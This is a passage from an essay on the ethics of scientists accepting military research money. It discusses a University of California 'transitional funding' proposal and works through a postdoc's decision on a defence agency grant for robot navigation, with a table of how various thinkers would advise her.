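In their 2025 contract talks, student workers at the University of California discussed asking for a similar measure, "transitional funding" to temporarily support students with moral objections to military money. *The Absurdity of Transitional Funding*, which Science for the People published with the Oliners for Palestine policy, opposed the idea from the left. It argued that computer science and aerospace students had no other funding to move to, that religious objectors could use the same rule against reproductive research, and that individual students giving up military money would distract from efforts to get the university to divest.

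The lack of other funding is a good reason for the university to pay. A rule that protected everyone's conscience would also protect a religious student, but that would be a small drawback, since she would only be leaving a project, not stopping it. The objection about divestment concerns tactics and offers little help to a student who has to decide this month whether to stay.

### A postdoc's two-year grant

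Suppose a postdoctoral researcher's contract ends in three months. A defence agency offers her a two-year 6.1 (basic research) grant to study how a robot can find its way through a building without a map or satellite signals. The grant would pay her and one doctoral student, and she could publish everything. The agency's call mentions both collapsed buildings and urban combat. She has also applied for a civilian fellowship. She has a one-in-five chance of getting it and won't hear for five months.

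The table shows what people with the main positions would probably tell her.

| Position | Advice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Grothendieck, Kuipers | Refuse | A civilian funder |
| Science for Peace | Refuse, because useful civilian research helps to justify the military budget | Moving the money to a civilian agency |
| Colorado State objector | Refuse while the government commits serious crimes | Better conduct by the government |
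| Wiener | Accept, unless she can foresee that it will help to kill civilians | A request from a missile team |
| Forge | Accept, since she isn't designing a weapon | A plan to use her work to guide one |
| Fichtelberg | Accept, after checking the likely use | An aggressive government, or a link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |
| Bryson | Accept, if it could make the military less harmful | Good reason to expect the opposite |
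| Utilitarian | Compare the results with what would happen if she refused | A more harmful or more useful replacement |

She should first ask the agency who will use the results. If it says a weapons laboratory will test her code every few months, Wiener and Forge would probably tell her to refuse, and Kutz would have a much stronger case that she shared the laboratory's aims. If the agency says it has no particular user in mind, these objections are much weaker, though the mention of urban combat means she can't claim complete ignorance.

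She also needs to know what she would lose by refusing. If she turns down the grant and relies on the fellowship, she has an 80% chance of having neither. Even if she wins the fellowship, she has to live for at least two months without pay. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Funding and Scientific Research* (2015) reports figures from Ghoshroy that the Pentagon funded 72% of electrical and 75% of mechanical engineering research at American universities. These are probably shares of federal funding rather than of all funding, but they suggest that a roboticist has few other sources of money. If she won the fellowship before she had to answer, she would lose little by refusing the grant, and even a mild objection might be reason enough.

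None of this would change Kuipers's advice. He would point out that she is about to hire a student whose salary will depend on the agency. If she accepts, she should tell applicants about the possible military uses before hiring one, and start applying for civilian money in the first year. She should also write down now which further work she would refuse, because the agency may offer her a 6.2 project to put the software on an armed robot just as the grant is running out, when her student still has a thesis to finish.
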